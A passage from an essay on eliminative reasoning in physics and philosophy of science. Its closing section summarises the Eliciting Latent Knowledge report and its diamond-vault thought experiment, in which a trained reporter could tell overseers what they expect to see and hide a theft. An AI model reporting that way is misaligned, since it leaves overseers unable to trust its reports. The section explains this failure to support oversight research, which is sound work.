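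Even people who share Galileo's aims have to decide which influences are accidents. Galileo himself counted density as a real cause of speed in 1590 but not in 1638, and the reasons he gave for the later view came from observations of real bodies.

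## Refutations that leave one possibility and refutations that leave many

Galileo's thought experiment about tied stones refutes Aristotle's law of fall but is consistent with many other laws, so he needed observations of real bodies to choose among them. Other refutations leave only one possibility. If one quantity must be greater than, less than or equal to another, and both "greater" and "less" lead to a contradiction, then the two are equal. Simon Stevin proved a law about slopes this way in 1586, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot used similar reasoning in 1824 to prove a law about heat engines.

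### Stevin's chain

Stevin, in *Inclined plane*, describes an upright triangle on a level base. Its two upper sides are slopes, one twice as long as the other. Fourteen equal balls, strung at equal distances, form a loop around the triangle. Four lie on the long slope, two lie on the short slope, and eight hang below, four towards each end. There is no friction.

If the four balls on the long slope pulled harder than the two on the short slope, the loop would start to move down the long slope. Once each ball had moved into the place of another, the loop would look exactly as it did at the start. The same difference in pull would remain, so the loop would keep moving for ever, which Stevin calls absurd. If the two balls on the short slope pulled harder, the loop would go round for ever in the other direction. So the two pulls are equal. The hanging balls pull equally on both sides, so Stevin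 can remove them without upsetting the balance, and four balls on the long slope balance two on the short one.

The argument works for any two slopes of the same height if we replace the balls with a uniform chain. Let the slopes have lengths L₁ and L₂. A chain that weighs w per metre puts a weight of wL₁ on one slope and wL₂ on the other, and these balance. What matters is how much weight lies on each slope, so we can also replace each piece of chain with a single body of the same weight. Two weights W₁ and W₂ therefore balance when

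W₁ / W₂ = L₁ / L₂.

If the slopes are two metres and one metre long, ten kilograms on the long slope balance five on the short one. Stevin then makes the short side vertical, so the weight on that side hangs from the string. Five hanging kilograms therefore hold ten kilograms on a slope two metres long and one metre high. In general, holding a weight W on a slope of length L and height h takes a pull of Wh/L. On level ground h is zero, and Stevin concludes that, without friction and other obstacles, the smallest weight could pull a ship or a wagon along.

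The argument is also more rigorous with a uniform chain than with the balls. The chain looks the same throughout its slide, but the balls return to their first arrangement only at intervals and might come to rest in between.

Stevin needs physics to reject the endless motion, but not to list the three alternatives. Without friction, a chain that someone had pushed would circulate for ever, so endless motion isn't absurd in itself. Van Dyck, in *Causality and the Reduction to Art of Simon Stevin’s Mechanics*, points out that Stevin excludes only a perpetual motion that starts by itself. A heavy body that moves because of its own weight has some position in which it would come to rest. A chain that started itself but had no such position would be unlike every other heavy body. Whewell traced Stevin's proof to the same idea, that gravity tends to produce equilibrium.

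As Mach held, we know from experience that this is true of gravity. It isn't true of every force. An increasing electric current in a coil produces an electric force that runs in circles around the coil. A ring of charged beads around the coil would start to turn, with energy from the coil's power supply, and would have no resting position to reach. Anyone who applied Stevin's argument to the beads would wrongly conclude that they stay still.

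The argument also depends on there being no friction. A rusty chain might stay still even if one side pulled slightly harder, so we couldn't conclude that the pulls were equal just because the chain was at rest. Van Dyck reports that Stevin's companion book on practical weighing describes a balance that readers could use to check the law of slopes.

### Carnot's engines

In *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (1824), Carnot asked whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and whether alcohol vapour or air might do better than steam. A heat engine takes heat from a hot body, such as a furnace, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to a cold body, such as the water that cools a steam engine's condenser. Its efficiency is the work it produces divided by the heat it takes in.

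A reversible engine can also run backwards with all the quantities unchanged. It then uses work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does. Carnot's model is a cylinder of air with a piston, which goes through four stages:

1. The air expands while touching the hot body and takes in heat from it.
2. The air expands further on its own and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
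3. The piston compresses the air while it touches the cold body, and the air gives up heat.
4. The piston compresses the air on its own until it is as warm as the hot body again.

Heat never flows between things at noticeably different temperatures, so a tiny change in temperature is enough to reverse the flow.

Carnot's theorem is that no engine is more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. Suppose that a reversible engine has an efficiency of 0.4 and a rival has an efficiency of 0.5. The rival takes in 100 units of heat and does 50 units of work, which we use to drive the reversible engine backwards. The reversible engine would need 125 units of heat to do 50 units of work when running forwards, and it would release the other 75 to the cold body. So when it runs backwards, it takes 75 units from the cold body and delivers 125 to the hot one.

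| | Change in the hot body's heat | Work done | Change in the cold body's heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival engine | −100 | 50 | +50 |
| Reversible engine, running backwards | +125 | −50 | −75 |
| Both together | +25 | 0 | −25 |

The only overall effect is to move 25 units of heat from the cold body to the hot one. This conserves energy but violates the second law of thermodynamics. In the German physicist Rudolf Clausius's version of that law, heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes as well. The rival engine is therefore impossible.

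Carnot had neither of these laws. He took heat to be an indestructible fluid, called caloric, that does work by passing from hot to cold, as water does by falling through a mill. If that were true, all 100 units of caloric that entered the rival engine would reach the cold body. The reversible engine could return them for 40 units of work, leaving 10 units of work created from nothing. Carnot found such a creation of power "inadmissible". Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, points out that this version of the argument needs only the premise that perpetual motion is impossible, not the second law.

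But caloric does not exist, and the contradiction disappears once we accept that engines turn heat into work. The reversible engine still uses 40 units of work to return 100 units of heat to the hot body, and 10 units of work are still left over. But it now takes only 60 units of heat from the cold body, which received 50 from the rival. The cold body therefore loses 10 units of heat, which become the extra work. Physicists needed a new reason to reject the rival engine. As Yoshida explains, Clausius and William Thomson supplied one by adding a principle about irreversible processes to the conservation of energy. Carnot had used a false background premise to reach a true conclusion, and his theorem was not secure until others replaced that premise.

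The theorem limits how efficient an engine can be, but it also leads to a positive law when engines A and B are both reversible. Neither can then be more efficient than the other, so they are equally efficient. Since this holds whether the engines use steam, air or alcohol vapour, the efficiency of a reversible engine can depend only on the two temperatures.

Carnot used this law to predict that different gases absorb the same amount of heat when they expand in the same way. If a litre of air and a litre of hydrogen start at the same temperature and pressure, and each doubles in volume at constant temperature, they should take in the same amount of heat. Nobody had measured this directly.

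The law doesn't tell us what the efficiency is. The power of a waterfall is exactly proportional to its height, but Carnot didn't know whether heat does more work in passing from 100 to 50 degrees or from 50 to zero. Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Carnot's theorem to define a temperature scale on which the efficiency is

1 − T_c / T_h,

where T_c is the temperature of the cold body and T_h that of the hot one. A reversible engine working between 500 and 300 degrees on this scale has an efficiency of 0.4.

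One might object that reversible engines don't exist. Norton even calls the idea contradictory, because a reversible process would have to be in perfect balance and yet move forward. For example, heat doesn't flow between two bodies at exactly the same temperature. Carnot's answer was that the temperature difference can be as small as we like.

This is a good answer, because a similar argument applies to imperfect machines. Suppose a machine does 40 units of work when it takes 100 units of heat from the hot body, but needs 41 units of work to return that heat. Then no engine working between the same temperatures can have an efficiency above 0.41, since it could drive this machine backwards and move heat from cold to hot with no other effect. If two machines each need one more unit of work to return the 100 units of heat than they do when taking it, their efficiencies can differ by at most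 0.01. The smaller these gaps are, the closer the two efficiencies must be. So the theorem doesn't depend on what would happen in a perfect engine, and it avoids the difficulty with Norton's infinitely large rotor.

### How two refutations can prove a law

Stevin compares the pulls on two slopes, and Carnot's theorem compares the efficiencies of two engines. For any two numbers a and b, exactly one of these is true:

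a > b, a < b, or a = b.

It is a mathematical fact that a must be greater than, less than or equal to b, so the exhaustiveness premise is safe. A background premise then rules out the first two possibilities, which proves that a = b. All the information about the world comes from the background premise. If chains started moving by themselves, the list would still be complete, but "a = b" would not follow.

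Schrenk's list of three possibilities for falling bodies was incomplete, because different pairs of bodies might behave differently. Stevin avoids this problem by considering one chain on one pair of slopes. The proof doesn't depend on which chain or slopes we choose, so the result holds for all of them.

To prove a similar result about falling, Galileo would have had to show that, of any two stones, the heavier can't fall faster than the lighter, but his thought experiment with the tied stones doesn't show this.

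Even when a list of possibilities is complete, refuting all but one gives us a positive law only if the remaining one is specific enough to be a law. For example, a falling body's speed is either proportional to the distance it has fallen or not, but refuting "proportional" leaves countless other rules, as it did for the springs.

### A law under which nothing could start to fall

Galileo once believed that speed is proportional to distance fallen, so that a body moves twice as fast after falling four braccia as after falling two. This law describes how one body speeds up as it falls and does not involve weight. In *Two New Sciences*, Salviati admits that the law sounds plausible, then argues that it would make falling instantaneous.

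The argument is only a few lines long, and it has puzzled readers since Galileo's time. Pierre de Fermat found it obscure, and Mach called it fallacious. In *Galileo’s Refutation of the Speed-Distance Law of Fall Rehabilitated*, Norton and Roberts think every step except the last is correct.

In their reading, Galileo starts from the fact that doubling all the distances and all the speeds in any motion leaves its duration unchanged. Each part of the path is twice as long, but the body moves along it at twice the speed.

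Suppose that speed is proportional to distance fallen. If we double every distance and speed in the first two braccia of a fall, we get the first four braccia of the same fall. The body would therefore take as long to fall two braccia as to fall four. We know from experience that it takes longer to fall four, so the law is false.

Galileo then says that only instantaneous motion could cover both distances in the same time. This is the mistake, because both times could also be infinite. We can divide the first braccio into stretches from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4 and so on. Each stretch is a scaled copy of the next, so they all take the same time. There are infinitely many of them, so a body that is falling now must have been falling forever and can't have started from rest.

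The law isn't self-contradictory, because Newton's mechanics allows a very similar motion. Norton and Roberts imagine sliding a small object up a frictionless dome at exactly the speed it needs to stop at the top. It keeps slowing down but never reaches the top. In reverse, the object slides away from the top and has always been moving. Near the top, its speed is almost exactly proportional to its distance from the top. To refute the law for falling stones, we therefore need the empirical premise that stones can start from rest, or that they take longer to fall greater distances.

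The historian Carla Rita Palmerino doubts that Galileo could have used the general fact about doubled motions. Norton and Roberts defend their reading in a reply, *The Scaling of Speeds and Distances in Galileo’s Two New Sciences* (2012). The reconstructed argument is sound whichever side is right about what Galileo meant.

Another historian, Edith Sylla, raised the more serious objection that the same argument would also refute the true law, on which speed grows in proportion to time. It would not, because under the true law, in suitable units, a body has a speed of 2 after falling a distance of 4, and a speed of 4 after falling a distance of 16. If we double the distances and speeds in the first part, the body has a speed of 4 at a distance of 8. That isn't part of the original fall, so we can't conclude that different distances take the same time.

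We can extend the refutation to many other laws. Suppose that the speed after falling a distance x is

v = kxᵖ,

where k and p are positive constants. The law that Galileo rejected has p = 1. Each stretch of the first braccio is half as long as the next one down, and the body crosses it at 1/2ᵖ of the speed. It therefore takes 2ᵖ⁻¹ times as long. If the stretch from 1/2 to 1 takes one unit of time, the others take the times below.

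| p | From 1/2 to 1 | From 1/4 to 1/2 | From 1/8 to 1/4 | Total time from rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 2.47 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.41 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 6.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | infinite |

The times add up to a finite total only if p is below 1. We can also see this from the formula for the time to fall from a height mark a to a lower mark b, both measured as distances from the start. For any p except 1, it is

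(b¹⁻ᵖ − a¹⁻ᵖ) / k(1 − p).

As a approaches zero, the time approaches a finite value if p is below 1 and grows without limit if p is above 1. For p = 1, the time is (1/k) log(b/a), which also grows without limit. So a body can leave rest only if p is below 1. Even then it need not, since a body that stays at the starting point also obeys the rule.

The refutation therefore rules out every p of 1 or more but none between 0 and 1. In the true law, p is 1/2, since a body that has fallen four times as far is moving twice as fast. That value is in the remaining range, but so are 1/4 and 3/4, and the argument doesn't favour any of the three. There are also many rules that don't have the form kxᵖ.

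Norton (2014), in *Invariance of Galileo’s Law of Fall*, explains how Galileo could have narrowed the range to one law. Galileo's rule was that the distances a body falls in successive equal intervals of time are in the ratios 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, whatever interval we choose. Norton asks which other laws give the same ratios for every choice of interval. If the body has a definite speed at even one moment after it starts, the only possibilities are

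distance = Ktⁿ,

where t is the time since the start and K and n are positive constants. One measurement then fixes n. If a body falls three times as far in the second interval as in the first, its total distance after two intervals is four times its distance after one. So 2ⁿ = 4, and n = 2. For a law of this form, p = 1 − 1/n, which gives p = 1/2.

This argument also depends largely on a symmetry. In Carnot's theorem we can exchange the two engines, and in Norton's argument we can change the unit of time. But whether the unit affects the ratio of distances in a real fall is an empirical question. For a stone falling through air, it does. If the unit is very short, the distances fallen in the first two intervals are close to the ratio of 1 to 3. If it is very long, the stone is near its terminal speed most of the time, and the distances are almost equal.

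## How far ruling out rivals supports what is left

Stevin and Carnot could be sure that their lists of possibilities were complete. Most lists of rival theories may be incomplete, because they contain only the theories somebody has thought of. Lucretius's argument from the spear that space is infinite fails because it overlooks a space that is finite but has no edge, which nobody at the time had conceived of.

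The argument is older than Lucretius, and Norton quotes a version by the Pythagorean philosopher Archytas, who asked whether someone at the edge of the universe could stretch out a hand or a stick. Norton pairs it with Aristotle's argument that the universe can't be infinite, because it rotates. In Aristotle's argument, an endless pointer turns about the centre of the universe, and an endless straight line lies some distance away. When the pointer is parallel to the line, they don't meet. At any angle beyond that, they have already met, because they also meet at half that angle. There is no first angle at which they meet, so Aristotle concluded that they never do, which is absurd.

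Aristotle was wrong to assume that there must be a first angle. But if both arguments had been sound, space would be neither bounded by an edge nor infinite. Anyone who had listed only those two possibilities would have had no options left, and might have suspected that the list was incomplete.

### Sharing out the probability

Someone who suspects a list is incomplete can set aside some probability for theories nobody has thought of yet. Philosophers call this remainder the catch-all. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.5, rivals A and B have 0.3 and 0.1, and the catch-all has 0.1. If a thought experiment refutes the target, the other three probabilities have to add up to 1, so we divide each by their original sum, 0.5.

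| | At the start | After refuting the target | After refuting B as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Rival B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Catch-all | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Refuting the target doubles the probability of A, of B, and of the catch-all, which is the possibility that the truth is something nobody has thought of. A is still three times as probable as B, so any reason to prefer A to B must come from something other than the refutation.

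This calculation assumes that the thought experiment rules out only the target theory. It may also rule out some rivals, as it does the square-root version of Aristotle's law.

In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, the philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff works out how far elimination can take us. If we refute every known theory except A, its probability becomes

P(A) / (P(A) + P(catch-all)),

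which is 0.75 in the table. We can't refute the catch-all in the same way, because it makes no definite predictions. If it starts out as probable as A, then A can never rise above one half, no matter how many other theories we refute.

### When a background premise is uncertain

So far we have treated the refutation as certain, but a reductio shows only that the target and the background premises can't all be true. Suppose that before the reductio the target has a probability of 0.5, the only background premise has a probability of 0.9, and the two are independent. The reductio rules out the case in which both are true, so we divide the probabilities of the other cases by their total, 0.55.

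| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target true, premise true | 0.45 | 0 |
| Target true, premise false | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Target false, premise true | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Target false, premise false | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The target's probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.09, and the premise's falls from 0.9 to about 0.82. The target loses more because it started out much less certain. If we had given the target a probability of 0.95, it would have fallen only to 0.66, and the premise would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.31. Astronomers were in roughly this position with Uranus, because they trusted Newton's theory more than their list of planets.

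Doubt about premises weakens long arguments more than short ones. If a reductio uses five independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all five are true is only 0.59. A target with an initial probability of 0.5 then falls to 0.29, which is too high to count as refuted.

*Evidence and Elimination* (2025) treats a theory and its auxiliary assumptions as one composite model and compares such models by how probable they make the data. On this view, elimination is a matter of degree and depends on how well the competing models do, which suits most laboratory evidence. A reductio is different because it reduces the probability of one combination to exactly zero, but it too eliminates a combination. To find the probability of the target alone, we have to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that contain it, as in the table.

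### Learning something that was already true

These calculations also raise a puzzle about who could learn from a reductio. The argument reveals a conflict between the target and the premises that existed before anybody noticed it. The rules of probability give every contradiction a probability of zero, so an ideal reasoner would never have given 0.45 to the case in which both were true, and would have nothing to revise after hearing Galileo's argument.

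The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a related problem about evidence that we already have. In 1915 Einstein supported the general theory of relativity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a theory T given evidence E is

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E).

If everyone is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) and P(E | T) are both 1, and E does not make the theory T more probable. Yet physicists rightly counted Mercury's motion in favour of Einstein's theory. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) replies that we should compare how probable that motion would be under Einstein's theory and under Newton's, even though we know it happened.

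This is a good answer for Mercury, which might have moved differently. It doesn't help with a reductio, because the target and the premises conflict whichever theory is true, so there is nothing to compare. We have to stop assuming an ideal reasoner and allow people to be unsure about logical facts, just as most of us are unsure of the thousandth digit of √2. Discovering a contradiction then gives us new information, but we lose the guarantee that our probabilities were consistent beforehand.

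Someone who has overlooked a contradiction in the target theory may also have overlooked one in rival A. Suppose A is the rule that lighter bodies always fall faster. Refuting Aristotle's law might raise the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.6. But once somebody runs Schrenk's reversed version of the argument, that probability drops to zero. So a refutation properly supports a rival only if people have tried equally hard to refute the rival.

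### Eliminative induction

Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its competitors. The philosopher Patrick Forber, as Kopf (2025), in *The problem of unconceived alternatives in science and religion*, reports, divides such an eliminative inference into two steps: constructing a space of possibilities, and then using observations to eliminate some of them. Kopf's example is a detective who suspects the butler, the gardener and the victim's partner. Clearing two of them convicts the third only if the murderer was on the list. (Engineers face the same difficulty when they argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard they could think of.)

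Duhem thought that physicists can never be sure they have considered every possible hypothesis. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes, he points out that one of two contradictory theorems in geometry must be true, but that an experiment showing that light is not a swarm of projectiles doesn't prove that it is a wave. He asked whether light was "forbidden to be anything else at all". John Stuart Mill had suggested that there are probably a thousand other hypotheses that we can't conceive of because nothing in our experience resembles them.

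If we count every logical possibility, a theory has infinitely many rivals. For example, however many points we plot on a graph, infinitely many curves pass through all of them. For this reason, *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that "no alternatives" makes sense only if we assume constraints that don't come from the data, such as a limit on how complicated a theory may be.

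Such constraints can come from knowledge of the subject. According to Norton's "material theory" of induction, every inductive inference relies on facts about its own field. In his argument about Galileo's law of fall, for example, the list of possible laws is infinite, but a fact about falling bodies ensures that the list leaves none out.

Making a list of rival theories complete by making it vague doesn't help. In Ruhmkorff's example from the study of human origins, one of four claims must be true: humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, both in Africa and elsewhere, or not at all. But as more genetic data came in, the debate became a contest between many theories about how much different archaic populations had contributed to modern ones. "Both in Africa and elsewhere" covers a range of these theories, which make different predictions, so researchers can't test it as a single theory.

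Philip Kitcher answers worries about theories nobody has thought of with "give us a rival explanation", and scientists will consider whether it is serious. That is sensible advice about how to spend research time, but it allows too much confidence in the theories we have. By this rule Lucretius could have been sure that space is infinite, since nobody could have named the alternative.

John Earman took the worry more seriously and found rivals that no evidence could separate. For example, general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that an observer couldn't tell apart even by living forever. Earman also discussed, as Ruhmkorff explains, how to adjust probabilities when somebody thinks of a new theory. One option is "shaving off", in which the new theory takes its probability from the catch-all. If the catch-all stands at 0.2 and the new theory seems to deserve 0.15,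 only 0.05 remains for theories still unknown. This has the odd result that each time we discover our list of theories was incomplete, we become more confident that it is now complete. The other option is to set all the probabilities afresh.

### Kyle Stanford's argument from history

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists' lists of possible theories have nearly always been incomplete. Aristotle's account of motion gave way to Descartes's, Descartes's to Newton's, and Newton's to today's theories. In each case, Stanford says, the evidence that seemed to support the older theory also supported the later one, which nobody had thought of yet. Since scientists have repeatedly missed such alternatives, he concludes that they are probably still missing some. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

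Stanford's argument differs from the familiar complaint that past theories turned out to be false. Defenders of science can answer that complaint by pointing out that today's theories are far more accurate than earlier ones. But Stanford's argument is about the people who think up theories, so a similar answer would have to claim that physicists today are more imaginative than Newton was, which is harder to believe.

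As Kopf sets out the argument, a missing theory matters only if it is serious enough for scientists to accept later, well supported by the evidence of the time, and really different from the accepted theory. Scientists don't need a complete list, because if they have considered 99 of 100 serious theories, the true one is very likely to be among them. Kopf extends the argument to philosophers and theologians who arrive at a concept of God by eliminating other accounts of ultimate reality. They have no better guarantee than scientists do that their list is complete.

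Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith reply that scientific communities have improved even if individuals have not. There are many more scientists than in the eighteenth century, and they are better organised and funded. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, answers that these communities have also become more conservative. Early scientists were mostly amateurs with money of their own, who could pursue any idea they liked. Professional scientists depend on the good opinion of their colleagues and, since the Second World War, on grants that other scientists review. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have approved the large bubble chamber he built to detect particles.

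Stanford also cites experiments on reviewing. In one from 1977, referees were more likely to recommend a paper that agreed with their own presumed theoretical views. In another, from 2000, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments higher than invented studies of unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence. These results make conservatism plausible, but they concern how reviewers treat unusual ideas, not how many such ideas people have. A community of a hundred thousand cautious scientists might still think of more theories than a few hundred adventurous amateurs.

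Ruhmkorff makes a different objection. History shows at most that people are bad at noticing rival theories when they exist, and it doesn't follow that today's theories have rivals. Stanford could answer that rivals did exist in his cases, which suggests that they are common. But he chose episodes in which a new theory replaced an old one. A theory with no serious rivals would never have been part of such an episode, and it might be among the theories we still hold. So we can't tell from these cases how often the list was complete.

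The argument's force probably depends on the field. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, conclude that its strength and reach vary from case to case. Anjan Chakravartty has called it a red herring, but Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, argues that it matters because it helps explain why science falls short when it does. Even if we can't say how many theories are missing, the argument is a good reason not to set the probability of the catch-all close to zero just because we can't think of another theory.

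### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists, however, sometimes count a failure to think of rivals as support for a theory. String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and its distinctive predictions concern energies far beyond the reach of any present experiment. Some physicists trust it partly because long efforts have produced no satisfactory alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that a failed search for alternatives can raise the probability of a theory.

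Let T be the statement that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the statement that scientists have looked for an alternative and not found one. An alternative has to meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions. Changing the value of one constant doesn't create a new theory, which makes it reasonable to suppose that the number of alternatives may be finite. The theorem has five assumptions:

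- If we already knew how many alternatives there are, learning F would tell us nothing more about T.
- The number of alternatives is independent of how hard it is to find one.
- A search is never more likely to fail when there are more alternatives, and never less likely to fail when the problem is harder.
- T is never more probable when there are more alternatives.
- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger number makes both T and a failed search less probable.

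From these it follows that P(T | F) is greater than P(T). A failed search makes small numbers of alternatives more probable, and T is more probable when the number is small. In symbols, let yₖ be the probability that there are k alternatives and tₖ the probability of T in that case. Let dⱼ be the probability that the problem has difficulty j, and fₖⱼ the probability that a search fails when there are k alternatives and the difficulty is j. Then

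P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ),

where the sum runs over all i, j and k. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket is negative. If i is larger, neither is positive. So no term in the sum is negative, and the fifth assumption ensures that at least one is greater than zero.

The theorem also holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are. In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014), Frederik Herzberg proved a version that doesn't assume that the number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty.

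These points don't establish how much a failed search for alternatives supports a theory. Suppose it is equally probable that there are no alternatives and that there are ten. The theory's probability is 0.7 if there are none (rather than 1, because one of the constraints might be wrong) and 0.1 if there are ten, so before the search it is 0.4. The search is certain to fail if there are no alternatives, but if there are ten, whether it fails depends on how hard they are to find.

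| Problem | Chance of missing all ten | Probability of no alternatives after the search | Probability of the theory after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Easy or hard, equally probable | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

A failed search for rivals is good evidence for the theory if the problem is easy, but almost no evidence if it is hard. If we don't know which kind of problem we have, the failure also raises the probability that it is hard from 0.5 to 0.61. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search might support the claim "this is too difficult for current science" more strongly than it supports the theory.

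The starting probabilities matter just as much. If we think there is only a 1 per cent chance that there are no alternatives, the theory's probability rises only from 0.11 to 0.13, even on the easy problem. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem can't guarantee more than negligible support, and that anything larger requires implausible starting probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the probabilities needed are plausible in a field with a record of success. The two positions are compatible, but Dawid's reply means that much of the support comes from the field's record.

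van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, attacks the assumption that fewer alternatives never make a theory less probable. He sees no reason why the number of alternatives should matter, since scientists don't draw theories like lottery tickets. His counterexample has ten equally probable hypotheses, five of which imply a certain background claim. If one of those five drops out, the background claim becomes less probable, and he then lowers the probabilities of the other four for that reason. But this counts the same evidence twice. When one of the ten hypotheses drops out, the probability of each of the others rises to one ninth, and the background claim becomes less probable only as a result of that change. His final probabilities add up to slightly more than 1.

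A better reason to doubt the assumption is that if only one theory meets a set of constraints, the constraints may be wrong. Suppose the detective believes that the murderer must have had a key, and only the gardener had one. The gardener may have done it, or the murderer may have climbed through a window. Ruling out alternatives supports the remaining theory only if we have good independent reasons for the constraints.

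### When a failed search is evidence

A failed search for rivals supports a theory to the extent that the search would have found a rival if there had been one. Effort alone doesn't show this, since people can search hard in the wrong place. It would help to know whether the same people, using the same methods, found the rivals to other theories in the field.

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. The same method could estimate how many possible theories there are. Suppose that two groups of scientists search separately and each finds ten. If eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8, or about 12, and the groups have found 12 between them. If only two are on both lists, the estimate is 50, and they have found 18. The estimate is too low if both groups had the same training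 and so tend to think of the same theories, which is why Stanford's point about conservatism matters even for a very large community.

The claim that few alternatives are likely to exist also needs support from outside the theory. Richard Dawid explains in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) that the theory's own data can't provide this support, because an unknown rival would fit them too. He therefore combines the failed search for alternatives with two other considerations. One is that similar theories in the field, chosen in similar ways, have usually passed their tests. The other is that the theory unexpectedly explains something it was not designed to explain. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) reports that significant support requires at least two of the three.

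The Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, is a case where this reasoning worked. Since the 1980s, physicists had believed that no other kind of theory could fit the evidence, and earlier theories in the field had done very well. So they expected to see signs of the mechanism at the Large Hadron Collider, and in 2012 they found the Higgs particle there. But Dawid and colleagues stress that physicists were confident in the general mechanism. They did not especially trust any one detailed model of it, because they could think of many.

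*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) warns that the history needed to establish a good record is extremely difficult to do properly, and adds that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best of the known alternatives. A record may also support less than people hope. Physicists have long preferred "natural" theories, whose constants don't need very delicate adjustment to fit the world. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) argues that past successes support only the part of this preference that already had a sound basis, not the part in dispute.

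Ruhmkorff thinks convincing evidence might take generations to gather, and he compares scientists to masons who begin a cathedral and don't live to see it finished. The evidence would include theories that stay stable for a very long time while well-funded people try to replace them, and a scientific culture that would have welcomed an unusual idea. Until we have that evidence, he suggests, some people can reasonably be more hopeful than others about current theories.

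The long absence of a rival theory proves little if few people were trying to find one. For about two thousand years, nobody described a space in which Euclid's geometry fails. Many able mathematicians studied the subject, but most were trying to prove Euclid right. In 1733 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Saccheri assumed that Euclid was wrong, derived a series of strange theorems and rejected them as contrary to the nature of a straight line. Most of those theorems now belong to a consistent geometry. Saccheri also considered the kind of geometry that allows space to be finite without having an edge, but he dismissed it because he took for granted that a straight line can be extended for ever.

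## What a series of failed AI oversight schemes shows

Saccheri tried to refute the rivals of a geometry he believed in, whereas AI safety researchers often try to refute their own proposals. An oversight scheme is a proposed way for people to check, correct or stop an AI system. Someone suggests a scheme, someone else imagines a situation in which it would fail, and the first person tries again. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the small non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this habit into an explicit method. It describes one failed scheme after another. The failures are thought experiments, since nobody had built the systems in question.

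### The diamond in the vault

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many moving parts, and the system can combine their movements in ways no person could follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of movements and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People say which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out movements that lead to such videos.

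After some movements, the diamond is missing but the video looks fine, because there is a fake on the pedestal or a fault in the camera. To predict the video correctly then, the predictor must represent the fake or the fault somewhere in its calculations, so it has information that people watching the video don't. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and they want a way to get the predictor to report it.

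Their method is a game in which a builder proposes a way to train an honest system, and a breaker describes a possible case where the training would go wrong.

The builder begins by adding a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Training adjusts the reporter's settings until its answers match those that people have supplied. Because people can supply reliable answers only about simple situations, the builder trains the reporter on those and hopes that it will also answer honestly when a situation is too complicated for people to judge.

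The breaker replies that this training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's position and puts it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the movements and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
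|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple, obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Complicated, hidden theft | No | No | Yes |

The training includes only simple situations, in which both reporters are right, so the supplied answers don't favour the direct translator. If the training produces the human simulator, people will hear that the diamond is safe when they most need a warning. Mistakes in the supplied answers favour the human simulator, because it copies them and so matches the answers better than the direct translator does.

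Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator, and under their rules that is enough for the breaker to win. The builder can answer by finding an inconsistency in the breaker's case or by showing that training would produce the direct translator, but not by saying that the case is improbable. For the case to count, the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong, the question must be one the model can understand, and the predictor must contain the right answer.

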